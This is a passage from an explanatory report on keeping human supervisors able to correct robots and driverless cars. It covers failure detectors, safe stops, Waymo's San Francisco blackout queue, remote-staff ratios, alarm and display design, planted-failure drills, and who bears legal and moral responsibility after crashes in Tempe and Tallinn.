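The second row shows how a calibrated threshold fails in new conditions. Engineers who aimed for false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs got 19% on familiar tasks but 37% on new ones. The third row uses a stricter method, which may give no threshold if the calibration cases do not support both the limit on false alarms and the target for failures caught in time. It gave none in 7 of 14 tests, so its averages cover only the other seven. On new tasks, the limit held in five of those seven tests and the target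 was met in four. Getting no threshold is useful because the fire service then knows before the mission that the detector cannot do what the service wants.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. More than half of the simulated runs failed. Suppose instead that a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs and its detector performs at the rates for new tasks in the second row. The detector would catch 31 failures in time and raise 353 false alarms, so only about 8% of all its alarms would be justified.

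### Results from physical robots

The physical tests are smaller than the simulations and so far have used tabletop robot arms, not robots in dangerous places. Podolinsky and colleagues recorded 399 runs of a Kinova arm doing eight tasks, such as closing a drawer, and 254 of them failed. They scored early detection on a scale where 100 is perfect and random alarms would get about 20 at most. The detector scored 48 on familiar tasks, compared with about 68 in the main simulations, and 26 on new tasks, compared with 39 to 47. Each physical test had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration, too few to support the stricter method.

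In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report better figures for a detector that predicts what the camera should see after each action. In three of four settings with two kinds of physical arm, it had an 87% to 93% chance of scoring a failed run higher than a successful one. However, this measure uses the highest score from the whole run, so the detector gets credit even for noticing a dropped toy after it has landed. In simulation, the detector's accuracy fell from 94% on tasks of about 250 steps to 78% on household tasks of about 8,500 steps, and searching a building is more like the household tasks.

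*SAFE* tested its detector on a physical Franka arm across 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. One version of the detector did best in these tests, although a simpler method came close. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tested a pair of detectors on six physical tasks. One tends to detect trouble early, and the other reliably detects erratic and dangerous movement. The robot raises an alarm if either detector is triggered, which catches more failures but also produces the false alarms of both.

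These results reveal little about how much time a person would have to respond. *SAFE* gives detection time only as a share of the run, and Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as timely even at the moment of failure. On their physical arm, more than half of the failures were failed grasps, which became apparent 4.7 seconds into the run on average. Even an alarm at the start of the run would usually have left a person only a few seconds. Five seconds was tight even for the drivers in the takeover simulator, who were sitting in the car.

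For fast actions, it therefore makes more sense for the alarm to pause the robot before calling a person. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated this with an arm that was about to miss a toy mushroom. The alarm paused the arm, another program moved it towards the mushroom, and the arm then picked it up. They did not measure how often such corrections work. An alarm that correctly predicts a failure is of little use if the response makes matters worse. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers should judge an alarm together with the action it triggers, by returning a robot to the same state and comparing the results of different responses.

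### When nobody answers

The firefighter may be talking to a casualty, or the concrete may have blocked the robot's question. The robot then needs a response that works without her:

| Response | When it works | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is out of the way in a place that will remain safe | It blocks a route, or fire or traffic reaches it |
| Retreat | The way back is open, and nobody depends on the robot staying | The route has closed, or the robot abandons a casualty |
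| Retry | The failure was a chance slip, and another attempt does no harm | The cause is still there, or each attempt adds to the damage |
| Continue within limits | Someone foresaw the situation and set suitable limits | The robot cannot tell that it has passed them |

Retreating also helps after a lost connection, because the robot can return to where it last had a signal and ask again. Retrying is the most tempting response and the easiest to misjudge. If a gripper misses a door handle by chance 30% of the time, three attempts will all fail in only 2.7% of cases. But if dust on the camera is causing the misses, the third attempt is no more likely to work than the first. If the robot is forcing a door near a gas leak, each attempt also risks a spark.

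Most designers make the robot stop when it cannot continue and nobody has taken over. This state is called a safe stop. Engineers of driverless cars call it a minimal risk condition, and the car typically reaches it by slowing down, pulling over and switching on its hazard lights. But as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out, a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not minimised any risk. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) describes a driverless vehicle designed for the hard shoulder. Its "Safe Halt" mode switched off its perception of its surroundings, so it could move into a lane full of lorries if it failed to stop.

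### Stopping on a road

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm what they should do. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), so many requests came in at once that replies were delayed, and cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on while traffic built up around them.

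A city official testified that police had to help move Waymo cars at four or more junctions, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. One of her staff rang Waymo and spent nearly an hour on hold. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car froze across a street, and an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting had to reverse and take another route. Each car may have correctly detected its own uncertainty, but a car's estimate of its own risk leaves out the patient waiting for the ambulance. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) makes the same objection to the minimal risk condition, because a car that reaches it may still be in other people's way.

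A stop can also become less safe with time. In July 2026, Waymo cars caught in holiday gridlock in San Francisco drained their batteries while idling and then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). *Automated vehicles* (2026) therefore treats a stop as a state the car must eventually leave. If the car is on the hard shoulder, a remote operator can let it wait for a while. If it has stopped in a traffic lane, the operator has to decide whether creeping to the shoulder would be more dangerous than staying there.

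A car that cannot tell whether a child is in front of it should stop. At a dark traffic light, though, the car already had a reasonable rule to follow and only requested confirmation. For each kind of request, designers can decide in advance what the car should do if nobody answers. After ten seconds, for example, a car with a clear view of the junction might proceed as at a four-way stop, while one with conflicting sensor readings pulls over.

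### Stopping in a fire

In the building with the gas leak, stopping could be right for one robot and wrong for the other. If gas surrounds the basement robot and nobody is near it, it should cut its motors. If the stairwell robot stops halfway down a narrow flight, it may trap the man behind it. He may also wait for it, as two people did with the Georgia Tech robot that pointed to a dark room.

When a robot stops in a fire, heat can destroy its electronics, and smoke can hide it from crews who might trip over it. It needs stopping places that the crew has chosen beforehand, such as the corner of a landing, and enough battery to reach one. A guide robot should also announce to the people following it that it can no longer lead them, since they could otherwise mistake a fault for an instruction to wait.

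### The Subterranean Challenge

Robots had to work without a reliable connection in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Teams sent robots into underground courses to find things such as mobile phones, backpacks, gas-filled rooms and mannequins that stood for survivors. *NeBula* (2021), by one of the teams, lists difficulties including darkness, dust, smoke, dead ends and rock that blocked radio signals. The final, held in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky, had a 60-minute prize run, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022).

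One response was to extend the network. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that the winning team used walking and flying robots, along with relays that the robots set up themselves. In earlier rounds, the team's four-legged robots had dropped small radio relays along their route so that the supervisor could still direct the robots and receive their reports. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes the system.

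Relays alone were not enough. The Australian team CSIRO Data61 underperformed in the tunnel round because it depended on an unreliable network. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes how the team then put more effort into autonomy than into better communications. Its robots divided the work among themselves, and the operator stepped in mainly to free a stuck robot or change priorities. The most successful robots spent long periods out of radio range. A team that included the University of Colorado made a similar choice for the final. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes how each of its robots could explore fully by itself, leaving the human supervisor free to make the few decisions that mattered most for the mission.

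When these robots received no word from the supervisor, they mostly continued within limits, using help when it was available but not having to wait for it. This suited the competition, where no lives were at stake because the survivors were mannequins. A robot that took a wrong turn lost time, and one that got stuck left its team with less of the search done. Real rescue robots were still mostly teleoperated at the time. The competition showed that robots could search for an hour with little human help, but it did not test whether they could recognise when a decision about a living casualty needed a person.

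## What keeps a human supervisor able to step in?

A supervisor can correct a robot only if she notices something is wrong, understands what it is, and has the time, controls and skill to act. Supervision can fail at any of these points. The operator in Tempe was not looking at the road. Some drivers on Volvo's test track saw the obstacle but did not realise the car would hit it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute. The second 737 MAX crew cut the power to the tail's motor but could not turn the tail back by hand.

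All four requirements have to hold at once. If the firefighter met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, she would rescue the robot in only 66% of cases (0.9⁴). An alarm that made her notice 99% of the time would raise this to only 72%.

### Alarms

People cannot watch closely for long when little happens, so designers add alarms. But too many alarms overwhelm the people they are meant to alert. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

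People also learn how much to trust an alarm. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms had been true. People would soon ignore most alarms from a failure detector like the one in the earlier example, whose alarms are true 8% of the time.

A good alarm shows the supervisor which robot is in trouble, what she should do and how long she has. Alarms with the same cause should appear as one message. If a firefighter's robot loses its connection in a basement, she doesn't need separate warnings about the picture, the map and the gas reading. Her tablet should also show how old the picture is, because a frozen picture of an empty corridor looks just like a live one.

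There is little evidence for particular alarm designs on robots. Test pilots found the arrows on the Auto-GCAS display helpful, but that is their opinion rather than a measured gain in reaction time. The Tempe operator responded quickly to an alert earlier that night, which suggests that a timely alarm can work, but this is a single case.

### Attention monitoring

Many cars check whether the driver is holding the wheel or use a camera to check where the driver is looking. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, rated such safeguards poor in 11 of the 14 partly automated driving systems it assessed.

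Stricter checks don't always solve the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the checks on drivers who use its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Four months later, the federal road-safety regulator began investigating whether the change was adequate, because updated cars had also crashed. Attention monitoring can make a person look, but it doesn't measure whether they understand what they see, and lack of understanding was the problem on Volvo's test track.

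Companies also need to keep remote staff attentive. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop driverless vehicles how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, replied that it limits personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the workspace, though its staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and blocks web browsing and video on their computers. Tesla uses software to detect inattentive staff. The companies gave no figures on whether these measures prevent mistakes.

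Waymo told the senator that its remote staff do not continuously watch a car or group of cars. When a car sends a request, a staff member answers it, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for the next one. This spares staff long, dull monitoring, which people do badly. But they will not catch a mistake that the car has failed to detect unless a passenger or someone in the street reports it.

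### Displays that show the robot's plan

Once a supervisor has noticed a problem, she has to understand it. Verhagen distinguishes two ways a machine can help: transparency, which means disclosing information such as the robot's next destination, and explanation, which means clarifying that information, for example by giving the reason for the destination. In a widely used model by Chen and colleagues, a display should cover what the machine is doing, why, and what will happen next. For the basement robot, the display might show "entering the room on the left", "highest gas reading so far", and "arriving in 20 seconds, reading uncertain because of dust".

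In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested such displays with 12 airline pilots at a NASA research centre. Each pilot acted as a ground operator who had to find new airports for six simulated aircraft under time pressure. A planning program recommended an airport for each aircraft. The simplest display gave the recommended runway and basic facts about it. A second version added the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%, and a third also gave the reasons for that estimate. Pilots could see all the underlying data in every version, so they could check the program's work.

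With fuller displays, pilots trusted the program more, accepted more of its recommendations, and were less likely to check the weather reports and airport charts those recommendations were based on. They checked more when the best available landing was risky, so they were still thinking about the decision. But the program always recommended the option it calculated to be best, and the experiment included no deliberately bad recommendations. It therefore shows that explanations reduce checking, but not whether pilots who check less would miss a mistake.

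Two other experiments did include mistakes. In 2016, Mercado and colleagues had people direct a mixed group of simulated robot vehicles with help from a planning program. The program's preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions. When the program also showed its reasons and uncertainty, people chose better plans and trusted it more. Their workload and response times did not increase.

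In the same year, Wright and colleagues tested a program that suggested routes for a simulated convoy and was wrong about a third of the time. People rejected more of the wrong suggestions when the program gave its reasons. When it gave still more detail about its reasoning, they again accepted too many. A 2022 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found that displays showing a system's reasoning had promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without clearly increasing workload.

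Trust is the least useful of these results for safety, because it rose both when the program was always right and when it was often wrong. A robot's explanation can also lead people to follow it when they shouldn't, as in the simulated evacuations. Explanations do seem to help supervisors detect errors, but this depends on what the display shows. A reason helps a supervisor catch a mistake if she can compare it with something she knows. "Highest gas reading so far" helps a firefighter who knows that the sensor fails in dust, while "optimal route" gives her nothing to check. Reasons also take time to read, and Sadler and colleagues note that in an emergency it may be better to show only what the machine is doing and what will happen next.

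A remote supervisor can misunderstand a scene even when answering a simple question from the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Markey's office on his inquiry, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote employee and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All seven companies in the inquiry had assured the senator that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice.

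### How many robots can one person supervise?

How much time a supervisor has for one robot depends on how many others need her. Robotics researchers estimate the largest number one person can handle, which they call fan-out, as

number of robots = time a robot runs unaided ÷ time each request takes + 1

If a robot runs for 10 minutes before it needs help and each request takes 1 minute, one supervisor can handle 10 ÷ 1 + 1, or 11 robots. While one robot runs by itself, she can help each of the other ten for a minute, then return to the first just as it needs her.

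This works only if the requests arrive in perfect order. If all 11 robots call at once, the last one waits 10 minutes. Even on an ordinary day, some requests will overlap. The following table keeps the same averages but lets both times vary at random, with many short intervals and a few long ones (an exponential distribution):

| Robots | Share of the supervisor's time spent helping | Average wait for help | Longest wait if all call at once |
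|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 12 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 52% | 38 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 2 minutes 9 seconds | 10 minutes |

With 11 robots, each request waits more than two minutes on average, even though the supervisor is idle 16% of the time. That wait may be fine for a robot mapping an empty warehouse but not for one leading a resident down the stairs. The formula gives the number of robots that would keep a supervisor fully occupied, which is more than she can safely supervise.

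The formula also leaves out the time a supervisor takes to notice which robot needs her and why. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one person supervising several drones. When they included the time that drones spent waiting for attention, their estimates of how many drones the person could manage fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators were slow to realise that a drone needed them. A 67% reduction would bring the 11 robots down to three or four.

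### What the driverless taxi companies disclosed

Driverless taxis are the largest test of the fan-out formula so far. Waymo (2026) stated that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. By the formula, staff who spend 30 seconds on each request can keep up if each car runs for about 21 minutes between requests. If each request takes 10 seconds, 7 minutes is enough.

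Nobody outside Waymo can check whether the cars run that long, because the company treats both its staffing ratio and the frequency of requests as confidential. None of the other six companies disclosed either figure to the senator. The 43 is only a rough guide, because not every car is on the road at once and the 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions, police and towing. Waymo added that its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers.

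Motional came closest to giving a trend. About 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. These figures are shares, so the total number of requests could have risen or fallen.

Human Progress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, took the 70 staff as evidence that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It contrasted Waymo with China, where it says regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, a rule they have since loosened. The inference is reasonable for an average day. But when many cars need help at once, a car that shares its supervisor with 42 others may have to wait behind all of them, compared with at most two if each supervisor has three cars.

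The companies were more open about how long a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the staff, and about what the vehicle does without help. The table combines their letters with later answers in the senator's report:

| Company | Delay in one direction (milliseconds) | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway |
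| May Mobility | 100 to 140, at worst 500 | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 to the staff, 80 back | Makes a controlled stop |
| Nuro | 200 | Goes into a safe state |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not stated |
| Waymo | 150 for US staff, 250 for staff in the Philippines | Drives on until it can pull over |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | Can pull over by itself |

Senator Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and points to research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This matters for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Delays matter less when staff only answer questions and the car drives itself. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for that kind of help.

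For a car waiting for an answer, the queue is usually the bigger problem. A two-minute wait is 480 times as long as a delay of 250 milliseconds. Waymo told the senator that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the employee's time to review the scene. Because that average covers millions of miles, it is a poor guide to the wait on a day when many cars ask at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

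One such day was 20 December 2025, two months earlier, when the power went out. A Waymo product director later told city supervisors that the cars had few problems early in the blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Later that evening, the cars came to more junctions with no working traffic lights and sent more requests for confirmation, and the staff fell behind.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. These stoppages total at least about 50 hours. Some cars may have stopped more than once, so the number of cars involved may be lower than the number of stoppages. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo cautioned that it cannot always tell from its records of such events whether a car could have moved without the help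 it received.

Such a queue can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 cars each send one request at the same moment and each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 staff would need 7 minutes to reach the last car. In practice it could take longer, because Waymo passes each request only to staff certified for that type, and a car that gets an answer may send another request at the next junction.

Three features of the power cut made the averages useless. It affected every car in the area, so their requests were not independent. It also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which can cut the link to remote staff just when cars need it most. Finally, some robotaxis were blocking others. An analysis from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society argues that staff might have to free particular cars first,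 which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

The overload also made it harder for people who could see the problem directly to reach Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and faced long waits. According to the city's transport authority, SFCTA, Waymo blamed the same surge of requests for the slow hotline. A supervisor needs a separate line for urgent outside calls, since a police officer beside a stalled car may understand the scene better than a supervisor watching through its cameras.

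The harm is harder to establish. According to a filing by SFMTA, the city's transport agency, city agencies reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand during the peak of the outage. These counts don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The city also acknowledged that its records were incomplete.

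Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Cummings, who studied waiting times in 2008 and now works at George Mason University, told reporters that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send to staff. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo is now giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with unlit signals more decisively. This is better than hiring enough staff for a citywide surge in requests, provided the cars judge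 the junctions correctly. The next disaster, such as an earthquake, may still trigger requests about situations that nobody has prepared the cars for.

More generally, Zoox said it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer taxis available. Waymo also paused its service during the blackout and told its cars to pull over. Reducing the fleet works best before requests start to queue, because a car already stopped in a junction still needs an answer from staff. Companies could test all these measures by sending their own staff a simulated surge of requests, but none of the seven described such a test to the senator.

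### Controls and practice

A supervisor who understands the problem in time still needs a way to fix it. Most of the seven companies give remote staff no way to steer. This protects the vehicle from hackers and from the dangers of driving over a slow connection, but some stopped vehicles must wait for someone to arrive. Motional may send its own field staff. In San Francisco, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company had relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars.

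Tesla's remote driving is a compromise between these risks, since it is slow, brief and possible only after the car has stopped. Waymo has a narrower tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can move the car forward at 2 miles an hour to get it out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training, so any employee who needs it will have to rely entirely on practice.

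The practice should include thinking as well as steering. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly well by hand, although many said they rarely did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. The firefighter may likewise remember how to work the joystick but struggle to tell where the robot is when its map is wrong. She could practise by driving it through a training building with the map switched off.

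The taxi companies train their staff to handle the requests their cars make. Motional's programme lasts about 60 days. Waymo uses recordings of real events and makes staff requalify every six months, and May Mobility turns sessions that employees handled badly into simulations for later training. These methods are sensible, but the companies published no results, and recordings of past requests cannot include new kinds of failure.

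### Drills with planted failures

Instructors can plant failures instead. Airport X-ray machines similarly add pictures of weapons to scans of real luggage, which gives staff regular practice at finding something they otherwise almost never see.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested the idea with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the program make planted mistakes during training, and they were later less complacent, checking its advice more thoroughly than the others. Participants still checked less than the task required, and a few followed a wrong diagnosis when the program eventually gave one.

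Drills lose much of their value if people can predict them. Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots responded quickly and correctly to emergencies presented in the familiar form used in training, but more slowly and much less consistently when the same kinds of emergency came as a surprise. In 2018, Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had trained with unpredictable and varied failures coped better with a new surprise than pilots who had trained with predictable ones. The groups were small and the test was in a simulator, but a supervisor who has learned a fixed sequence of faults would probably have similar difficulty with an unexpected one.

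A fire service should plant failures only where they cannot hurt anyone, such as a training building. During a real search, a false gas reading could endanger the crew or teach them to dismiss a true one.

### A test for the gas-leak robots

Before using the two robots at a real leak, the fire service could run searches in a training building, with actors as residents and a computer feeding the gas sensors false or true readings. Most searches should contain no planted failure, so that crews don't come to expect one. The others could include these:

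| Planted failure | Correct response | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads "no gas" in a dusty room that contains gas | Question the reading and check it another way | Whether the firefighter questions it, and how soon |
| The picture freezes while the robot keeps driving | Stop the robot | Distance it drives before she stops it |
| The map puts the leak in the wrong room, and the robot asks to force that door | Refuse | Share of requests she wrongly approves |
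| Both robots call while a resident is talking to her | Answer the more urgent call first | How long each robot waits |
| The stairwell robot stops halfway down the stairs | Take the controls and clear the way | Time until a resident can pass |
| The link drops while the gas reading is rising | None: the robot must force no doors and return to the stairs | What the robot does alone |

For each failure, the testers should record separately whether the firefighter noticed it, understood it, had time to correct it, and did correct it. To test understanding, they can pause the search and ask her what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. They should also count how often she stops a robot that is working properly, and report each firefighter's first failure separately, since only the first is a real surprise. If crews also steer the robots by hand in matching searches, the service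 can compare the harm under each kind of control.

The service should then repeat every failure with nobody answering. If a firefighter rescues the robot 95% of the time, that is good evidence for supervised use but not for unsupervised use, when she can't rescue it. The service should rule out unsupervised use if, even once in these runs, the robot does something that could seriously injure a person, such as forcing a door in a room full of gas or stopping where it traps a resident on the stairs. The engineers would then have to fix the cause and restart the count.

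A few runs without a dangerous action are not enough to lift that restriction. After 20 such runs, the true rate of dangerous actions could still plausibly be as high as 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the service would need 299 such runs in a row, in conditions like those of a real search. Engineers could do many of them in simulation, but only if physical runs in smoke and dust confirm that the simulated robot fails in the same ways as the real one.

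## Who is responsible once a person has handed over control?

Suppose the fire service skips these tests. The basement robot loses its radio link and forces a door, and a spark ignites the gas. The firefighter could no longer stop the robot, but she had the tablet and gave the last order, so an investigator will probably start with her.

Whether a person who has handed over control is responsible for an accident depends partly on which question is being decided. A criminal court decides who deserves punishment, an insurer works out who must pay, and a regulator wants to know who has to prevent the next accident. These can be three different people or organisations.

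### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they could hardly control. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks that pipes were clogging but had not shut down the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant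 but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish also discusses the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, a known problem on this model, and the autopilot switched itself off. A co-pilot then kept pulling the nose up during a stall. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the crew then cannot cope, the failure is counted as theirs alone.

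Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard about these accidents only after months of inquiries, and that the technicians could not have seen the fault. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

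A few famous accidents illustrate this pattern without showing how common it is. The pattern has some experimental support. In 2020, Awad and colleagues reported that people blamed the driver more than the automated car when the two shared control and both made a mistake in an imagined crash. Elish limits her claim to how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and does not extend it to legal liability.

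### The Tempe prosecution

Elish wrote about the Uber crash in Tempe before anyone knew whether the safety operator would face charges. Because of a possible conflict of interest, a prosecutor from another Arizona county took the case. In March 2019, that prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). The prosecutor's office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

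Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that the operator had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was only a matter of time.

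The two sides also disagreed about what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB had concluded that her personal phone distracted her. If her lawyers were right, she was looking at a tool her employer had given her. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested the two accounts.

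Much of this fits Elish's description. Uber had removed the second operator, switched off Volvo's emergency braking and rarely checked whether its staff were watching the road, yet only the operator has been convicted of a crime. According to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company. Visual Expert, a website on human error and accidents, finds it very surprising that the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause while accepting that people monitor automation badly.

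But she had more control than the metaphor suggests. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator could have prevented the crash, and nothing in the car's design stopped her from putting her phone away. Her conviction is therefore not simply misplaced blame. It still seems unfair that nobody else at Uber faced similar consequences, since her guilt does not excuse the company's decisions. Uber did reach a financial settlement with relatives of the woman who died.

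The law may explain some of this. Drivers have a clear, long-established duty to watch the road, but NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that companies faced no federal requirements for managing risk when testing automated vehicles on public roads. A prosecutor who wanted to charge Uber would have had fewer specific rules to cite.

### Two crashes in Tallinn

On 23 July 2026, a Bliq taxi in Tallinn, Estonia, collided with another vehicle while its driver was steering it by remote control from about 15 kilometres away. Nobody was hurt. The taxi had stopped on the pedestrian crossing at a red light. According to ERR News' *Estonia's first remotely operated taxi crash raises accountability questions*, the police said that the driver then decided to continue and accelerated. Cars in the other lanes gave way, but they hid the taxi from a vehicle in the bus lane.

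A 24-year-old man was in the remotely driven taxi as a safety driver. He could brake in an emergency, but a police officer quoted in LASI.LV's *Tālvadības taksometra avārija* said the decision to drive on was the remote operator's alone. Under Estonian law, that operator has the same responsibility as a driver behind the wheel. ERR News reports no penalty.

Responsibility is much easier to assign here than in Tempe. The remote driver chose the action that led to the crash, whereas the Uber operator failed to stop an action that the software had chosen. The blame in Tallinn also did not fall on the person in the car, who had the least say. Bliq said that its technology worked correctly and that human error caused the crash. That may well be true, but the company has an interest in saying so, and a remote driver depends on its cameras and connection.

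If the connection had failed, it would be harder to hold the driver responsible. In Britain, the Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023) examined the law on people who control a vehicle on a public road from outside it. It advised the government that remote drivers should not be liable for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

A second crash in Tallinn, in October 2026, involved a delivery robot that had no driver to blame. The robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked hard to avoid it. Up to nine standing passengers were hurt, and the robot drove away, according to ERR's *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*. Starship, the robot's maker, told reporters that people do not watch each robot at every moment because the company has several thousand worldwide.

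The injured passengers can be compensated even if no supervisor is to blame. According to ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, they can claim from the bus's insurer no matter who caused the accident. If the robot was at fault, the insurer can try to recover the money from the robot's owner.

Driverless taxi companies use an arrangement between these two. Their remote staff answer questions from a car but, the companies say, do not drive it. Koopman warns in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that neither the designer nor the operator may then be accountable for a crash. The moral crumple zone puts too much blame on one person, but here each side could blame the other. A remote employee who gives a car wrong information can say that the car should have rejected it, while the company can say that the software acted reasonably on the information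 it received.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for what they wanted to preserve, but they did not agree on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because that person may influence only an unimportant part of the process or press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The person may also be unable to respond in the circumstances or not know what the machine can do.

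Their definition adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. Roughly, people control what they do if their actions come from their own way of deciding and would change if they had good reason to act differently. For example, someone walking into a shop is in control if they would turn back on seeing smoke. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines by setting two necessary conditions.

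The first requirement is tracking, which means the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Because a spark could kill someone, the firefighter does not want the robot to force doors near gas. The robot tracks that reason if it leaves doors alone when gas is present, but not if its sensor fails in thick dust and it forces a door anyway.

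The second is tracing, which means that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. This person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the firefighter ordered the robot not to force any doors if the link dropped, and understood the reason for that order. What the robot does when the link drops then traces back to her. But suppose the robot forced the door because of a factory setting she did not know about, chosen by an engineer who never considered gas leaks. Tracing then fails, even though both of them contributed to the explosion.

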